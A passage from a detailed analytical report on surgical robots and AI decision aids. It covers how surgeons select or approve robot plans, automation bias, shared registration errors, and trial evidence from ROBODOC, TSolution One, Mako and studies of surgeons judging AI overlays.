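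The difference between one pilot in ten and four in ten is too small to rule out chance (Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a *p*-value of about 0.30). The first flight provides firmer evidence that suggestions influence experts. Of the 20 pilots whose software could suggest routes, 18 took the computer's path close to a storm, compared with two of the ten who drew their own. Both that path and the wider ones were reasonable. On the second flight, the suggestions helped. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose one with headwinds that added about eight minutes, compared with one of the other 20.

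Layton and colleagues recommend that the computer show the best route of each kind, such as one north and one south of the storm, so that the pilot has to compare them. They did not test this, and they warn that users may fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one. A needle planner could likewise show paths that enter the skull at widely separated points. The sepsis software instead listed the treatments with the lowest predicted risk, so its results leave open whether a set chosen for contrast would work better.

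Some evidence suggests that people can use sets of options well. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, cite a study of a Google tool that offers several possible diagnoses for a skin condition. Physicians and nurses who used it improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) also reports that people use such sets effectively. In these tasks, though, the options remind people of answers they may be able to recognise, whereas a surgeon comparing two cutting paths has to predict what each will do.

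### Time and a reason to look

Choosing takes time, even when it doesn't improve the result. According to the U.S. Air Force, a known problem of automation is that decision aids make decisions take longer, often without making them as accurate as hoped. In the sepsis experiment, physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case. That much time matters little in the week before a knee replacement, but it is a long time to keep a robot idle inside an abdomen if the surgeon must choose after every stitch.

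It is harder to give surgeons a reason to check plans than the time to do it. If one plan in 200 is bad and a proper check takes two minutes, a surgeon who checks every plan spends an average of 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours, for each bad plan among them. After a hundred good plans, a quick glance would seem to work just as well. Automation bias can develop this way even in a careful person, and telling surgeons to pay attention doesn't change how rare bad plans are or how long checks take.

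Disagreement with the software may be a better reason to look. Seven physicians in the sepsis experiment wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. A robot could create this effect by asking the surgeon to mark a preferred entry point before it shows any plan. If the software's best path starts 2 mm from that point, a short check may be enough, but if it starts 3 cm away, the surgeon has a specific difference to explain. However, the surgeon has to do some planning, which uses up part of the time the robot was meant to save.

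Asking for approval only before steps that can't be undone would help here too, because a surgeon who gets few requests has more reason to take each one seriously.

### Refusing every plan

*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes systems that show users a set of possible answers and force them to pick one, with no right to refuse. Users then don't have to judge when to trust the software, and its designers can control how often the right answer is missing from the set.

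Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested this on 2,751 people recruited online, who labelled photographs from 16 categories. Without help, people were right 76% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time. In the strict version, people had to choose from the classifier's set of suggested categories, while the lenient version also let them pick "Other" and name a different one. People did better with the strict version at every competitive setting. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains why. When people were free to leave the set, they lost more correct answers by leaving sets that contained the right category than they gained by leaving sets that lacked it.

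With a refusal button, people will sometimes refuse a good plan. But the strict design has a drawback that surgery can hardly accept. When the right answer is missing from the set, the user is certain to fail, even if they would have succeeded alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez call this counterfactual harm. If the set lacks the right answer in 5% of cases, and the person would have got half of those right alone, the system causes a failure in 2.5% of cases, however many others it improves. They found a trade-off between accuracy and this harm, and developed a way to keep the harm below a limit that the user sets. The method depends on assumptions about how people choose from smaller and larger sets, and the stronger of the two can't be verified by experiment.

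The same group then moved from single answers to a series of actions, which is closer to an operation. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game about stopping a wildfire on a 10-by-10 grid. At each step, an AI scored the burning squares, and the player could put out only a square whose score was close enough to the best:

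*score of the square* ≥ *best score* − *ε*

(The full rule adds a little randomness.) The scores run from 0 to 1. If *ε* is 0, the player can only do what the AI would do, and if it is 1, the player can take any action. Players did best with *ε* at about 0.1, outperforming players without help by about 30% and the AI alone by 2.3%. Most of the improvement over unaided players came from the AI, but letting players choose among its better options also helped.

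A surgical planner could use a similar rule instead of showing a fixed number of candidates. With a vessel weight of 3, the three needle paths had totals of 2.00, 2.40 and 2.45. A tolerance of 0.3 would leave only path A, while 0.5 would show all three. The surgeon would see several plans only when the software scored them nearly equally.

The right tolerance is hard to find. The researchers collected 16,000 games to find theirs, and they call the game a toy. Losing a game harms no one, so they could let people play at bad settings to find the good ones. They also knew that the AI was much better at the game than the players. That is not a safe assumption for a surgical planner, particularly when the patient is unusual.

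A surgeon who refuses a robot's plan can usually fall back on a way of operating that they know well, whereas a person who went outside the set in the labelling task had to find the answer alone and was often wrong. This makes the freedom to refuse more valuable in surgery, as long as the fallback is ready. If refusing means fetching other instruments, releasing a leg from its clamp and explaining a 40-minute delay, the surgeon has a strong reason to accept a doubtful plan. "None of these" should therefore be as easy to press as any of the candidates, and should lead straight to editing, a new plan or operation by hand.

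### Doing what was chosen

The surgeon accepts a plan on a screen, but the tool's effect on the tissue is what matters. The tool can bend, as STAR's did in the pigs, and the tissue can move after the surgeon accepts the plan.

Designers can reduce the gap by having the software check the registration separately before the first cut and cancel an approval if the tissue has moved beyond a set limit, roughly as STAR's replanning rule does. After that, protecting the patient depends on the surgeon taking over, which people may not do well when they have only been watching a machine.

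The classic experiment on this is in Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Kaber and Endsley's earlier paper gives more detail of what appears to be the same experiment. Thirty university students watched boxes of different sizes and colours move towards the centre of a screen, and earned rewards for removing them before a deadline. They couldn't remove every box, so they needed a strategy. The researchers divided monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out between the student and the computer in ten ways. In some trials the automation failed three times, and the student had to work by hand for a minute.

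The students benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while it worked. After a failure, students recovered worse if the automation had been carrying out the task for them. They recovered particularly poorly if they had lined up targets in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley think these students missed what was happening because they were concentrating on later targets. A surgeon who has approved a long row of stitches and is thinking about the next part of the operation could be in a similar position.

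One of the ten arrangements, called "Rigid System", matches the robots discussed here because the student only selected an option and shared the monitoring. Performance did not differ significantly from that in an arrangement where the computer also made the selection. The students understood the state of the task less well when they had to select by themselves, perhaps because selecting distracted them from watching.

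Overall performance was worse when the student and computer generated options together than when either did so alone, although one of the arrangements with joint generation was among the best at keeping boxes from reaching the deadline. This result is more relevant to editing plans than to selecting them, because a surgeon who reworks the robot's plan is generating options jointly with it. It seems to conflict with the sepsis experiment, where changing the advice helped. The most likely explanation is that the students had boxes moving towards a deadline, while the physicians could study each case for as long as they liked. If so, editing is better suited to planning before an operation than to the middle of one.

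The students' difficulty in taking over probably applies to surgery more than the finding about selection does, because anyone who stops acting has to catch up before acting again. Removing boxes takes no medical judgement, so the students had little to contribute to the selection, whereas a surgeon may know something about the patient that isn't in the scan. A surgeon also has years of practice at the manual task. Jamieson and Skraaning question more broadly whether models based on levels of automation have much predictive value for real, highly automated systems. Their doubt is a good reason not to base a rule for operating rooms on a study of 30 students removing coloured boxes.

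### A model with invented numbers

A simple model shows how the first four premises combine. Let *c* be the chance that the set contains an acceptable plan, *e* the chance that the surgeon picks a bad one anyway, and *r* the chance that the surgeon refuses when all the plans are bad. The chance that the robot carries out a bad plan is then

*P* = *ce* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)

The first term covers sets of plans that include an acceptable one, which the surgeon passes over. The second covers sets with no acceptable plan, where the surgeon picks one instead of rejecting them all. For comparison, suppose the software's own first choice is bad 6% of the time. All these numbers are invented.

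| *c* | *e* | *r* | Bad plan carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 7.75% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 6.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.4 | 3.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 5.55% |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.4 | 1.1% |

In the first row, the surgeon picks correctly 95% of the time when an acceptable plan is available, but the patient would still be safer if the machine chose. Wrong picks account for 4.75 percentage points and failures to refuse for the other 3. To match the machine without refusing more often, the surgeon would have to reduce *e* to about 3.2%. With *e* at 0.5%, letting the surgeon choose clearly helps.

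The extra candidates add little. The software's first choice is always in the set and is acceptable 94% of the time, so *c* would be 0.94 even if the set contained nothing else. At *c* = 0.95, the other candidates supply an acceptable plan in only one more case in a hundred. In the remaining five, the surgeon has to refuse every plan.

If the software instead offers only its first choice for approval, and the surgeon again refuses 40% of bad plans, the robot carries out a bad plan in 0.06 × 0.6 = 3.6% of cases. That is less than half the figure in the first row and almost the same as in the third, where the surgeon picks wrongly only once in 200 times. With approval, the surgeon can't swap a good plan for a bad one. The surgeon can still refuse a good plan, but this need not raise the error rate much. If the surgeon refuses one good plan in ten, and operating by hand goes wrong 5% of the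 time, bad plans and failed manual operations together account for about 4.2% of cases.

Selection does better than approval only if the extra plans are acceptable when the first is not, and the surgeon can recognise them. Both conditions hold in the last row of the table. Adding two near-copies of the first plan meets neither condition, since the copies will usually be bad in the same cases.

The real values of *c*, *e* and *r* will also depend on each other. Larger sets of plans may raise *c* but make picking harder, and patients who are difficult for the software may be difficult for the surgeon too. The STAR experiments measured none of the three. The model also leaves out preferences. If both alignments of a knee implant are acceptable, choosing between them doesn't change *P*, though the patient may care a great deal which one is chosen.

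## Errors that such systems introduce and prevent

Before the surgeon sees a plan, a scanner has measured the patient and software has turned the scan into one or more plans. After the surgeon accepts one, the robot still has to find the patient's body on the table, cut in the right place and stop if something goes wrong. Refusing a plan can therefore catch only errors that already exist when the surgeon looks and that show on the screen.

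### From the scan to the last cut

*Active robotic technologies for total knee arthroplasty* (Stulberg and Zadzilka, 2021) describes step by step how TSolution One, a robot that mills bone for knee replacements, is used in patients. The manufacturer builds a 3D model of the bones from the CT scan and draws up a preliminary plan based on the surgeon's usual preferences. The surgeon checks the model and the landmarks on the bones, changes the size or position of the implant if necessary, formally accepts the plan and saves it to a CD or USB stick. The surgeon still decides where the implant goes, but starts from the manufacturer's proposal.

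In the operating room, the surgeon registers the knee by touching about 36 points on the thigh bone and 35 on the shin bone with a probe on the robot's arm. This happens after the surgeon has accepted the plan, so reviewing the plan cannot reveal a bad registration. STAR measures the bowel before it plans, so any measurement error is already in both plans when the operator chooses between them.

The table gives one possible error for each stage, mostly from knee surgery.

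| Stage | Possible error | Can choosing or refusing a plan catch it? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The patient moves during the CT scan, which distorts the bone model | Sometimes, if the distortion is obvious | A check of the scan's quality before planning |
| Registration | The probe touches cartilage where the model shows bare bone, so the robot misplaces the knee | No | Rejection of a poor match, and a separate check on a known point |
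| Generation | The software puts the centre of the hip in the wrong place, which tilts the planned leg | Yes, if the surgeon checks the landmark | Confirmation of each landmark before planning |
| Display | A screw looks safely inside the bone from the front but not from the side | Only if the surgeon asks for the other view | Views from several directions, with distances in millimetres |
| Selection | The surgeon means to accept one plan and saves another | No, because the choice is the error | A display of the accepted plan before the first cut |
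| Delay | The leg shifts in its clamp after registration | No | Probes that detect movement and stop the cutter |
| Execution | The cutter catches a tendon that the plan does not show | No | Protected zones around soft tissue, and limits on force |
| Monitoring | A stitch misses a layer of bowel and nobody notices, which is a risk with STAR | No | A sensor in the tool that checks each stitch |

TSolution One has several of these safeguards. It rejects a registration if the points match the model badly, and the surgeon has to touch some or all of them again. Before milling each bone, the arm checks that it can reach everything it has to cut. Probes in both bones stop the cutter if the leg moves, and two small markers let the team restore the registration afterwards. With these safeguards, an error that would have gone unnoticed interrupts the operation instead. This is usually better, but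 somebody then has to finish the operation, sometimes by hand.

A robot could make every cut exactly as planned and still leave a knee too tight on one side, because the plan leaves out how tight the ligaments are. The robot gives no feedback on this, so the surgeon adjusts the ligaments after the robot has finished cutting. Stulberg and Zadzilka advise surgeons to allow for this when they review the plan.

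### Why the candidates share their errors

Candidate plans that look very different can still depend on the same scan, bone model and registration. If the scan misses a small vessel, the software can't plan paths to avoid it, and may even report ample clearance for a path that runs through the vessel.

A registration error is harder still to see. Registration places a point *x* of the scan at *Rx + t* in the robot's coordinates. Suppose the rotation *R* is right, but the shift *t* is wrong by an amount *δ* that is 3 mm long. The robot then goes to *Rx + t + δ*. For matching points *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> on two candidate paths, the distance and direction from one to the other are

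(*Rx*<sub>1</sub> + *t* + *δ*) − (*Rx*<sub>2</sub> + *t* + *δ*) = *R*(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)

The error cancels out when the paths are compared, so the comparison can't reveal it. The clearances on the screen don't change either, because the software measures them within the scan, where neither the path nor the vessel has moved.

Suppose a robot has to drill a screw hole through a pedicle, a short bridge of bone beside the spinal canal. In this made-up example, the pedicle is 7 mm wide and the drill is 4 mm wide. The software offers three parallel paths, and the registration is off by 3 mm towards the canal.

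| Path | Planned bone on the outer side | Planned bone on the canal side | Actual bone on the canal side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm further from the canal | 0.5 mm | 2.5 mm | −0.5 mm |
| Down the middle | 1.5 mm | 1.5 mm | −1.5 mm |
| 1 mm nearer the canal | 2.5 mm | 0.5 mm | −2.5 mm |

A negative number means that the drill breaks through into the canal. On the screen, all three paths lie inside the bone, and a careful surgeon would probably pick the middle one. The drill would then go 1.5 mm into the canal. Adding a hundred more candidates would not help, because a 4 mm drill in a 7 mm bridge has only 3 mm of room, so even a path along the outer wall would touch the canal.

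The same thing shows up in probabilities. Say the registration is bad in 2% of operations, and each plan also has a 5% chance of a fault of its own. If those separate faults are independent, all three plans have one in only about 1 operation in 8,000 (0.05<sup>3</sup>). The chance that all three are bad is therefore

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> ≈ 2.01%

Almost all of that comes from the registration, and adding more plans can't bring the total below 2%. In the earlier model, *c*, the chance that the set contains an acceptable plan, therefore can't rise above 0.98. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, since plans made from one scan will share other faults.

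A surgeon can get some protection by preferring plans with wider safety margins. After a 3 mm error, path A in the earlier needle example would still clear the nearest vessel by at least 7 mm, while path B might clear it by only 1 mm. But the surgeon who picks A has not detected the error, and the needle tip still ends up 3 mm from the target.

Errors in rotation affect some candidate plans more than others, because they move points far from the centre of rotation more than points near it. One plan may therefore be much safer than another, but the surgeon has no way of telling which.

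The surgeon can check the registration by touching a landmark that was not used to compute it and seeing where the software shows the tip of the probe. If the tip appears 3 mm inside solid bone, the registration is wrong. A good match at the points already used is weaker evidence that the registration is accurate, because the fit can still be poor elsewhere.

Automatic checks of registration exist but are not good enough to rely on alone. Cho and colleagues describe one method for checking the match between X-ray images and a 3D scan that failed in over 6% of cases, even in the one application it was meant for. In Cho's experiments, people were not reliable at checking the match either. Another group has tried showing surgeons how confidence in the registration varies across the surgical field, so far only in simulated tumour removal. Surgeons could then at least avoid a path through an area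 where confidence is low.

### What went wrong with ROBODOC

A robot can follow a good plan accurately and still injure the patient. The clearest evidence comes from hip replacements with ROBODOC, TSolution One's predecessor. In *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement* (2003), Honl, Dierk and colleagues randomly assigned 154 patients to robotic or manual surgery.

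| | ROBODOC | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 74 | 80 |
| Average difference in leg length | 1.8 mm | 9.6 mm |
| Average tilt of the implant's stem in the thigh bone | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Average operating time | 107 min | 82 min |
| Patients whose hip dislocated | 11 of 61 | 3 of 80 |
| Repeat operations for dislocation or limping | 8 of 61 | 0 of 78 |

The robot was more accurate on both measures, but its patients dislocated their hips far more often. In every repeat operation, the surgeons found a torn tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the hip. Honl and colleagues believe that muscle damage caused the extra dislocations. The plan covered the implant and the bone, so reviewing it would not have shown a surgeon the risk to the tendon. Patients in Germany later sued over injuries from ROBODOC operations.

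The robotic group shrank from 74 patients to 61 because the system failed in 13 operations and the surgeons finished by hand. Leaving those 13 out makes the comparison less fair, but it can't explain the robotic group's higher dislocation rate. Even if none of them dislocated a hip, including them would make the rate 15%, against 4% in the other group. By two years, the groups no longer differed on any of the three scores for pain and function.

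*Comparison of Surgical Time, Short-term Adverse Events, and Implant Placement Accuracy*, which pools randomised trials of hip surgery, reports 12 dislocations after robotic surgery (4.4%), compared with a rate of 0.7% after manual surgery. Honl's trial is probably among those pooled, and if so, it supplies 11 of the 12 dislocations. The pooled rate would then be weak evidence about newer robots.

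ROBODOC also prevented some injuries. Surgeons working by hand shape the inside of the thigh bone by hammering in a rasp, which can split the bone. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*, a 2025 review, includes a trial with five such fractures in the hand-rasping group, significantly more than in the robotic group. *Evidence for robots* cites a different trial, with 71 patients, in which severe embolic events (material from the bone getting into the bloodstream) were less common with ROBODOC.

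In Martin Börner's first 100 ROBODOC knee replacements in Frankfurt, the leg was exactly on the planned axis in 97 cases and within 1° of it in the other three, according to *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty*. Five of the 100 operations had to switch to manual surgery, and there was no comparison group.

*Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty* (Nogalo, Meena and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 21 studies and found that injuries caused by the surgery were more common with active robots, which cut by themselves. Among the 32 ROBODOC patients in one trial, there was one ruptured tendon below the kneecap, one dislocated kneecap, two fractures and one injury to the peroneal nerve or its surroundings. In another trial, the robot scraped the same tendon in two of 50 patients. These are small studies of old machines, and the review mostly compares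 different hospitals. Still, most of these injuries are to parts of the knee that a plan for cutting bone doesn't protect.

Only studies of active robots reported abandoned robotic operations. The most detailed one describes 22:

| When the team gave up on the robot | Operations |
|---|---|
| During planning | 2 |
| After anaesthesia, before the first incision | 5 |
| After opening the knee, before milling | 5 |
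| After milling had begun | 10 |

The review reports 62 robotic knees for this study in one place, but its percentages elsewhere imply about 100 operations, so surgeons abandoned either about 35% or about 22% of them. The last row matters most because a surgeon who gives up during milling has to finish the robot's cuts by hand, while one who gives up during planning has lost only time.

### The American trial of TSolution One

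Before the FDA cleared TSolution One for knees, eight surgeons used it on 115 patients between February 2017 and December 2018. None of the surgeons had used it on a patient's knee before. Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* (2019) reproduces the FDA summary of the results. The trial had no control group and used published figures for manual surgery as the comparison. The manufacturer, THINK Surgical, paid for the trial, and Stulberg is a paid consultant with a financial stake in the company.

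The main safety result contrasts with ROBODOC's history. None of the 115 patients had any of the seven serious complications the researchers looked for, which included fractures, dislocations, and damage to tendons, nerves or blood vessels. In published manual surgery, the rates of these complications add up to 7.6%. If the robot's true rate had been the same, only about one in 9,000 such trials would have had none of these complications by chance. However, the trial excluded patients with severe deformities or earlier open surgery on the same knee, so its cases were easier than average. It was also too small to rule out rare harm. A complication that affects one patient in 200 would more likely than not be absent from a trial of this size.

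The researchers counted 34 adverse events that the device or the procedure might have caused, and attributed five to the device. Three of those five were stiff knees that doctors had to bend under anaesthesia. In another patient, the team left two of the small markers in the bone, with no apparent harm over the next 12 months.

In the trial, 15 of the 115 legs (13%) ended up 3° or more from the planned alignment, against 32% in a review of 1,376 manual operations. These figures are not directly comparable, because the older review counted legs that were not straight, while the trial counted legs that did not match their plan. In 40 of the 115 operations, the plan was to restore the knee's original alignment, which is often not straight. The trial was designed to show that the robot could halve the misalignment rate to 16%. The observed 13% is below that, but allowing for chance, the data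 support only a fall to about 20%.

Stulberg and Zadzilka report that all the positions the robot controlled were within 1.5 mm or 1.5° of the plan. This probably refers to averages, because the slope of the cut on the shin bone differed from the plan with a standard deviation of 1.3°, which would normally put about a quarter of patients beyond 1.5°.

The robot completed its work in 107 of 115 patients. In three of the other eight, it never started cutting, once because someone accidentally switched it off and twice because the arm failed its check of the workspace. In the remaining five, it milled the thigh bone, but the surgeon had to cut some or all of the shin bone by hand.

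There were 15 misaligned legs among all 115 patients in the trial, and 12 among the 107 who followed its protocol. The eight patients left out of the second group are probably the eight whose robotic surgery was not completed, since the numbers match. If so, three of the eight incomplete operations left a misaligned leg. That is far too few cases to prove anything, but it fits the worry that switching to manual surgery partway through is riskier than operating manually from the start.

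Surgeons don't always use the implant size in the plan they accepted. According to Medical Dialogues' *Active robotics for TKA*, the thighbone part of the knee implant was the planned size in every patient, but the shinbone part was the planned size in only 77%. The figures don't show whether the other plans were wrong or the surgeons changed their minds after seeing the knee.

### What reports from ordinary use can show

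Trials are too small to find rare failures, so regulators also collect reports of problems. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* analyses 521 reports that the FDA received about robotic hip replacements between 2017 and 2021. The reports describe 146 delays (18 minutes on average), 71 switches to manual surgery, 77 injuries and 38 further operations.

Risks can't be calculated from these numbers because the database doesn't record how many operations took place. Seventy-seven injuries would be a rate of 0.77% in 10,000 operations and 0.077% in 100,000. Hospitals also leave many problems unreported. The reports do show what can fail. More than half of the events were hardware failures during surgery, most often a broken handle or platform for hammering the implant into place.

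Broken handles are also easy to notice, but a surgeon may never find out that a registration error put an implant 3 mm out of place, and the patient may notice only a sore hip years later. Reports of this kind therefore probably understate the errors that matter most for planning software.

Hospital records include the total number of operations. *Lower Intraoperative and Immediate Postoperative Complications* uses records of 367,894 hip replacements, 7,863 of them robotic, and finds that early complications were less common with robots. But the study was not randomized, and surgeons used robots less often for urgent cases, which made up 3.7% of the robotic operations and 8.8% of the others. Sicker patients in the manual group could explain some of the difference in complications.

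Careful records from a single hospital avoid the reporting problem but cover few operations. *Robotic-Assisted Spinal Instrumentation from C1 to S1* describes 50 spine operations in the UK and records no inaccurate registrations in 48 of them. This result is compatible with a true rate of inaccurate registration of up to about 7%. It also covers only the errors that someone noticed, because the hospital did not formally grade how accurately the screws were placed.

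### Whether accuracy helps the patient

Having a robot carry out the plan reduces some errors. Implants usually end up closer to their planned position, and on phantoms, STAR spaced its stitches more evenly than surgeons did. Accuracy also depends less on experience. In *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?*, a 2026 study, the team needed 39 operations to reach its normal speed, but alignment was consistently accurate from the first cases.

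Patients care more about whether the knee hurts and how well it works. The best recent evidence on these outcomes is RACER-Knee, a British trial that reported results in August 2026. It randomly assigned 339 patients to conventional surgery or to surgery with the Mako, the robot whose cutting tool the surgeon guides by hand. The researchers kept patients from knowing which they had received, for example by making fake incisions in the conventional group where the robot's tracking pins would have gone (Vaishya, 2026, *RACER-Knee Trial*).

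| | Mako | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 168 | 171 |
| Average distance from planned leg alignment | 2.0° | 2.8° |
| Forgotten Joint Score at one year | 49.2 | 50.2 |
| Patients with serious adverse events | 16 | 16 |

Patients who notice their artificial joint less score higher on the Forgotten Joint Score. After adjustment, the robotic group scored 1.5 points lower (95% confidence interval 7.5 lower to 4.5 higher). The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of 12 points would matter to patients, so the trial rules out a benefit of that size at one year. The robotic operations took 10.5 minutes longer and cost about £950 more, according to the University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes*.

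Some studies are more favourable. *Robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty with MAKO is associated with improved functional outcomes*, a 2025 review from before RACER-Knee, found that Mako patients scored 5.5 points higher on the same measure after six to twelve months. But results varied widely among the studies it combined, and 5.5 points is less than half the difference that RACER-Knee's researchers considered meaningful. *Imageless handheld robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty showed better clinical outcomes*, a randomised trial of a handheld robot by Bollars, Nathwani and colleagues, also reports better results at one year. *Robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty demonstrates superior early functional outcomes*, a study of 845 patients, reports better results too. However, the hospital's scheduling of surgeons determined which of those patients got the robot, and the robotic group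 also had a different alignment method, so the robot may not be the reason for the better results.

RACER-Knee may have found no benefit because 0.8° is too little for most patients to feel. The average could also hide a few cases of severe misalignment that a robot would have prevented, and Vaishya suggests looking for a benefit in those cases. Surgeons may also not yet know which position is best for each patient. In that case, the robot would be reaching the wrong target more precisely, and improving the plans would help more than improving the cutting.

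An Australian trial called RASKAL is relevant to that last explanation because it varied both the plan and the tool. Meneghini (2026), in *From My Perspective™…The Incision Point…The Robot in the Room*, summarises its results in 303 patients. Half had surgery with the Mako and half with computer navigation, which guides the surgeon's own cuts. Within each half, some plans aimed for a straight leg and others for functional alignment, which fits the implant's position to the patient's ligaments.

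The choice of plan greatly affected how often surgeons had to loosen soft tissue, which they did in 44.8% of the straight-leg operations but only 8.1% of the others. Two years later, the two groups' average scores for pain, function and quality of life were only 0.3 points apart. The robot made no significant difference to the scores either, though it shortened operations by 11.5 minutes and 82% of surgeons preferred it. *Functional Versus Mechanical Alignment in Robotic-Assisted Primary Total Knee Arthroplasty* reports some concerns about the trial's reliability, partly because of missing data. But if the trial's result holds, the choice between two sound alignment plans matters little to the average patient. It could still matter to particular patients, if anyone could predict which plan suited them.

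Surgeons guided the Mako's cutting tool themselves in both trials, so the results don't apply directly to robots that cut alone. Stulberg and Zadzilka summarise several single-hospital studies of those robots, which found fewer misaligned knees but no identifiable difference in how patients fared. One later report found a slightly better quality of life. Differences in how long the implants last would take many more years to appear, and the RACER-Knee researchers plan to follow their patients for ten years.

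## Whether surgeons notice bad proposals and take over in time

A surgeon has to notice that a plan is bad before refusing it, and that something is going wrong before stopping the robot. Whether surgeons notice in time is hard to study in an operating room, because nobody would knowingly give a patient a faulty plan. Most of the evidence therefore comes from surgeons judging still pictures, volunteers checking whether an X-ray lines up with a scan, and doctors reading test cases with deliberately faulty advice.

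### Automation bias

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* describes two forms of automation bias. People may follow a recommendation despite evidence against it (an error of commission), or fail to act because the system raised no alert (an error of omission). A surgeon makes the first error by accepting a needle path through a vessel that is plainly visible on the scan, and the second by overlooking bleeding because the software gave no warning.

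Researchers first described the bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The review describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement in medicine. In it, 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had simulated it. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

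| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the advice was wrong. The gap between the columns somewhat overstates the harm from wrong advice, because correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists. Measuring that harm would require comparing the last column with how the same radiologists would have done without advice.

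In a study cited in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, clinicians using a computerised diagnostic system abandoned their own correct decision to follow its wrong advice in 6% of cases. The effect was much smaller than in the mammography experiment, though the tasks were too different to compare directly.

Advice that is only slightly wrong can mislead experts. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test in which researchers shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by a single category, to keep them plausible, and the six radiologists still followed wrong advice. Many errors in surgical plans would be of this kind, such as a cut 3 mm out of place that looks much like a good one.

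Doubting advice doesn't always lead people to reject it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The study suggests that people may accept advice because it looks plausible, saves effort or is hard to check. All three reasons would apply to a surgeon reviewing a robot's plan.

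But some clinicians trust software too little. The same pilot study cites an experiment in which 223 dermatologists mostly relied on their own judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies. Ten found over-reliance or related biases, while others reported that clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing a mistake. Some surgeons, then, may not approve whatever appears on the screen.

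### Surgeons shown wrong cutting lines

In *The surgeon in the loop*, Morais and colleagues (2026) showed 19 surgeons 20 still frames from gallbladder operations, with mock AI overlays that suggested where to cut. The surgeons accepted 76.9% of the correct overlays and 60.6% of the wrong ones (43 of 71 responses).

The surgeons could therefore tell the two apart, but only slightly. Psychologists measure this ability with a number called *d′* ("d-prime"), which separates how well people discriminate from how willing they are to say no:

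*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of wrong overlays that the surgeons rejected (39.4%), and *F* is the share of correct overlays they rejected (23.1%). The function *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. *d′* is therefore −0.27 − (−0.74), or about 0.47. A *d′* of 0 would mean that surgeons rejected wrong and correct overlays equally often. With a *d′* of 2, they could reject 84% of the wrong overlays and only 16% of the correct ones.

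Telling surgeons to be more suspicious would not help much at this level. If *d′* stayed at 0.47 and surgeons became strict enough to reject 90% of the wrong overlays, they would also reject about 79% of the correct ones and would soon stop using the system. To catch more errors without rejecting more correct overlays, surgeons need better information about each proposal or more skill at judging it.

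At these rates, this kind of approval would be a weak filter in ordinary use. Suppose, for illustration, that software makes 1,000 proposals and 5% of them are wrong.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 950 correct proposals | 731 | 219 |
| 50 wrong proposals | 30 | 20 |

Of the 761 accepted proposals, 30 (4%) are wrong. By reviewing the proposals, the surgeons lower the error rate from 5% to 4%, but they reject about 11 good proposals for every bad one. The earlier model of selection and approval used an invented figure, that surgeons refuse 40% of bad plans. Morais and colleagues found that they refuse 39.4%, so the assumption now looks less arbitrary.

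Still, 71 responses are few, and many came from the same surgeons. Even if every response were independent, the true acceptance rate for wrong overlays could be from about 49% to 71%. The acceptance rate alone also doesn't show that the overlay changed anyone's mind, since a surgeon might have chosen the same wrong line without the overlay.

The test was also very different from an operation. Surgeons looking at a still frame can't move the camera, pull on the tissue or wait for a clearer view, as they usually would to settle a doubt about anatomy. Mistakes couldn't harm a patient, since no robot was about to cut. During an operation, surgeons would have more ways to check a proposal but also more to attend to, and it isn't obvious which would matter more. Each frame showed only one overlay, so the experiment is evidence about how well surgeons approve or reject a single proposal, but not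 about how well they would choose among several.

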